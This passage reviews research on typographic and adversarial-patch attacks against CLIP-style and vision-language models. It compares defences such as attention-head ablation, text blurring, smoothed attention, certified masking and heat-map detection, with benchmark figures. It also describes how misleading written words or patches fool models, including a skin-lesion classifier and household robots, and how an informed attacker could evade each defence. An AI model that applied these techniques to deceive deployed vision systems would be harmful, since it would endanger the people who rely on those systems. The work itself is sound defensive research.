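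Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated handwritten word on a sticky note. They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour. They then tested 99 CLIP-type models on both versions. A model's answer was either the object's name or the written word, whichever had the text vector closer to the image vector. With the word visible, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average.

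Guessing would score 50% on this test. OpenAI's largest CLIP transformer scored 99.2% on the clean copies and 33.9% with the word visible, so it chose the word over the object about two thirds of the time. CLIP's ResNet-50, which is convolutional apart from an attention layer that pools its final features, fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, so the effect doesn't require self-attention between patches. Accuracy with the word visible also depends heavily on training data, ranging from 68.4% to 91.8% across ten versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different collections.

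### The heads that pass on written words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of misleading words inside OpenCLIP models. They wrote the name of a wrong class on each image and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written class. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probe for the written class was right more than 99% of the time. Both probes generally improved after attention modules and got worse after feed-forward modules.

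To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured

text share = class token's weight on text patches / its weight on all patches

If the class token gives 0.4 of its weight to itself, 0.45 to text patches and 0.15 to other patches, the text share is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. A few heads had unusually high shares, all in the second half of the model. A head that always favours the bottom of the image would also have a high share if the text were there, so a high share alone doesn't show that a head responds to text.

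The next step tests each head's effect on the prediction. Starting with the highest share, Hufe and colleagues set a head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept it off only if accuracy on the attacked images rose. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with and without misleading words:

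| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

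Accuracy under attack rose by 17 to 22 points, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On other clean datasets, the largest loss was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. Accuracy fell most on a test of word recognition, where ViT-B dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% and losses across all models and both versions of the test ranged from about 8 to 30 points.

The researchers also changed the attention weights directly. In the selected heads, they set the class token's weight on itself to a fixed value and rescaled its weights on the patches so that the total remained one. Higher values reduced the written word's effect on the prediction. This is causal evidence that these heads carry information from the text patches to the class token.

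In ViT-B, the head with the highest text share seems to use the class token as an attention sink. It gave more weight to patches when an image contained text and more to the class token when it didn't. Some unaltered ImageNet photographs also drew high patch attention, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

The method also worked on a CLIP-based melanoma classifier. On one set of skin lesion photographs, misleading labels reduced the classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

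Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks aren't differentiable, so an attacker can't optimise them with gradients. But an attacker can try different words, sizes and positions without gradients and keep whatever works. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, describes SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model plans what to write and where to put it. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even with physical text.

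### How a word differs from a captured key

Lovisotto's attack used adversarial patches to make one key attract many queries. A written word usually covers several image patches, and the effect Hufe's group found depends only on the class token's query in a small set of heads. These heads normally respond to text, a learned function that the attacker exploits.

The two attacks also require different degrees of precision. An optimised patch can fail if it moves by one pixel, whereas the sticky notes in the SCAM photographs worked with different handwriting, under different lighting and across nine phones, and larger notes were more effective.

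A written word also supplies evidence for a particular wrong class, which redirected attention alone can't do. Gu and colleagues optimised a single patch to make DeiT-small predict a chosen wrong class, and succeeded on 24.9% of images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to add misleading class names to ImageNet-100 photographs. Five CLIP models chose the written class for 31% to 37% of these images. Ordinary lettering can therefore steer a prediction without any optimisation, although the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because Gu's model chose among 1,000 classes.

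Because of this difference, a defence against one attack may not stop the other. Limiting how much weight a single token can receive may stop an attack that draws attention to one key, but several text patches can each stay below the limit. Switching off the heads that respond to text may stop a misleading word, but an optimised patch can still affect the output through the other heads.

### Removing the text from the image

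A defence can act before the image enters the model. As a comparison for their own method, which switches off attention heads, Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find words in the image and blurred them. In all five models, blurring did better than switching off heads. On ViT-g, accuracy under attack was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with the heads switched off. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

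The 11-point gap on ViT-g suggests that the word still affects the prediction after the selected heads are turned off. It could reach the class token through other heads, or through patch tokens that picked up information from the text earlier. The lettering hiding part of the object can't explain the gap, because blurring doesn't restore what is underneath.

Blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation after the initial search. Blurring also removes text that a user may want to ask about. To avoid this, *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits only text that is likely to influence the answer to the user's question. It makes two copies of the image, replaces the original text in each with a different irrelevant text, and checks whether the model gives consistent answers. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works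 with closed models.

On four vision-language models, QuISE had a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. These are presumably the shares of misled answers it corrected and of correct answers it spoiled. An attacker who knew about either defence would look for lettering that the text detector misses but the model still recognises.

### Finding the heads by what they pass on

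Hufe's text share uses only attention weights, so it can't show whether a head passes on anything from the text. Liu and colleagues combine the weights with the values. They choose a random direction u in a head's output and calculate how much the output along u would change if the query's score with patch j rose slightly:

effect = weight of patch j × (patch j's value along u − average value along u)

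The average is weighted by attention. If a text patch has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3, and the average is 1, its effect is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A patch whose value equals the average has no effect, however large its weight. The method repeats this calculation for many random directions and selects heads in which text patches have unusually large positive effects. It then makes the class token in those heads attend only to itself.

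Without a defence, the five CLIP models averaged 57.7% on the edited ImageNet-100 photographs. The table compares three defences:

| Defence | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui, leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token to the text that describes each class. It can still be the better choice for some models and datasets. On one set of 180 handwritten attacks, ViT-L reached 77.2% accuracy with Defense-Prefix and 68.3% with the method of Liu and colleagues.

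Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, far less data than Hufe's group had used. On three sets of handwritten attacks, their method scored about 7 points higher on average than this version, but less than 5 points higher than Hufe's published results. The main experiments don't include an attacker who knows which heads are turned off.

### Image encoders inside vision-language models

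A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions. Westerhoff and colleagues tested eleven such models on their photographs by asking each to choose between the object and the written word:

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
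| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the same image encoder, the OpenAI CLIP transformer that scored 33.9% on its own. The higher score of the 34B version therefore suggests that a stronger language model can partly compensate for a vulnerable encoder. The 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA model, so size alone isn't enough. In a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one gave no clear gain against the attacks and lowered overall performance.

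Switching off text heads also helps much less here. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 70.1% to 71.7%. These gains are small compared with the gain of nearly 20 points in CLIP, though Liu and colleagues call them substantial. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

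Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Their defence keeps text information out of the class token, but many vision-language models use the patch tokens, which still contain it. Liu and colleagues set the output of selected heads to zero for all tokens. Their model has no class token, so they chose the heads by examining attention from the first patch, at the top left, which they argue probably gathers information about the whole image. But high-norm tokens often form wherever the image is redundant, so the top-left patch may not be a good substitute for the class token in every photograph.

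### Smoothing the query-key scores

Against optimised patches, a defence can act on the scores before the softmax. Gu and colleagues proposed smoothed attention, which divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1:

smoothed weights = softmax(scores / T)

Suppose one key stands out among 197 tokens and the other 196 have equal scores. The table shows how its share of one query's attention changes:

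| T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 3% |
| 99% | 42% | 6% |

Smoothing weakens useful attention too. If ten patches on a bird each have a score of 3 and the other 187 tokens have a score of 0, the bird patches receive 52% of the attention weight at T = 1 and only 19% at T = 2. A trained model may tolerate this because the residual connection keeps each token's old content and other layers can supply the missing information.

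Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made ViT more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced clean accuracy, but they give these results only in a graph. Smoothing also helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. It made very little difference to Swin, whose local windows already limit how many queries one patch can reach.

They also claim that smoothing always brings an attacked token closer to its clean version. This needn't be true, because smoothing moves all weights closer to 1/197, so a harmful patch that starts below this share would gain weight. Even if its weight doesn't change, a patch can do damage through its values.

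The paper doesn't report whether the researchers optimised new patches against the smoothed model, so its results may overstate the protection against an informed attacker. At T = 2, the attacker needs twice the lead in score to get the same weight. A key of ordinary length that matches the query perfectly, with a score of 8, would receive 22% of the attention instead of 94%. But learned projections can produce longer keys, and the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues raises the scores directly, so an attacker could use it to optimise for the larger lead.

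### Limiting the weight of one token

A stricter defence would cap each attention weight and share the surplus among the other tokens. With a cap of 5%, a key that would have received 99% gets 5%. Unlike smoothing, the cap holds even if the attacker finds a key with a much higher score.

But the limit applies to one layer at a time. Suppose every other token gives the patch 5% of its weight in all 12 layers, and the patch attends only to itself. Under rollout, which counts the attention output and the old token equally, the patch would receive 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%, of the class token's total. If an attack covers four patches, they could also receive 20% together in each layer.

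A cap would also affect natural sinks. OpenCLIP became much less accurate when Jiang's group silenced the neurons that create these sinks. A cap that exempts registers and the class token might avoid some of this loss, but the model would need to be tested with the cap in place and probably retrained.

*STRAP-ViT* separates some tokens from the rest and applies random transformations. The randomness makes it harder to tailor an adversarial patch to one exact computation. An attacker who knows about the defence would optimise the patch to work on average over many random transformations, so a fair test has to include this kind of attack.

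### Masking with a guarantee

Certified masking guarantees that no patch up to a given size can change some predictions. In one common design, the model classifies an image many times, each time using only a narrow vertical band, and the most frequent class becomes the final prediction. Transformers suit this design because they can leave out the tokens of hidden squares instead of filling the squares with black pixels. Gu and colleagues cite a certified defence for vision transformers by Salman and colleagues.

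Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, each band is 19 pixels wide, and a band starts at every pixel column, wrapping around at the edge. This gives 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so it can change at most 50 votes. If "dog" has 150 votes and "cat" has 40, the worst attack moves 50 votes from dog to cat, and dog still wins 100 to 90. With these sizes, the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 100 votes.

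The proof covers every possible patch of this size, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence, but it doesn't cover images with smaller leads. It doesn't depend on how the patch affects attention, because bands that don't touch the patch give the same votes as before. The defence requires 224 small classifications instead of one, and it probably loses some accuracy because each vote comes from a narrow strip of the image.

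Written words can easily be too wide for this protection. A word 100 pixels wide could touch 118 of the 224 bands, which is more than half, so even a unanimous vote would not be safe. In Liu and colleagues' edited photographs, the added text noticeably changed a median of 11.5% of the pixels, whereas a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2%.

### Detecting an attack from attention or heat maps

Some defences try to flag suspicious images without changing the prediction. In Hufe's study, the total weight that one ViT-B head gave to patches distinguished images with added text from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. This means that in about 89% of random pairs with one image from each group, the image with added text had the higher total. Some of the errors probably came from originals that already contained text. The head detects text whether or not it is misleading, so it would also flag a correctly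 labelled bottle.

Abnormal attention is a less reliable sign of an adversarial patch. Natural sinks can also receive heavy weight, and Lovisotto and colleagues found successful patches that barely changed the last layer's map. Gu and colleagues found that the largest gradient usually lay outside the patch, so a detector that used only the pixel with the largest gradient would miss most attacks.

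Su and Luo use the signed heat maps from BiCAM. For each image, they divide the total evidence for the predicted class by the total evidence against it:

ratio = sum of positive values / sum of negative values, ignoring the minus signs

If the patches have values of 3, 1 and −2, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. The detection score is the ratio for the attacked image minus the ratio for its clean original. On VOC photographs with objects from at least two classes, three standard attacks raised the ratio:

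| Attack | Average increase in ratio | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.57 | 0.781 |
| C&W | 0.79 | 0.842 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.46 | 0.764 |

These attacks normally add faint noise to the whole image, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial patches or written words. A more basic problem is that the score requires the clean original. A deployed system has only the image it receives, and if it also had the original, it could compare the two directly.

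The published figures are also hard to reconcile. By definition, a clean image differs from itself by zero. For PGD, the average increase was 0.57 and the standard deviation was 0.31. If the increases follow a bell curve, about 97% of attacked images would score above zero, which would give an AUC of about 0.97 instead of the published 0.781. The clean images in the test may have had varying scores, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them.

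The detector doesn't change the model's predictions, so its drawbacks are false alarms and an extra backward pass for each image. Su and Luo acknowledge that they haven't compared it with dedicated detectors or tested it against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could add the ratio to the attack's objective and look for noise that changes the prediction while keeping the ratio near its original value.
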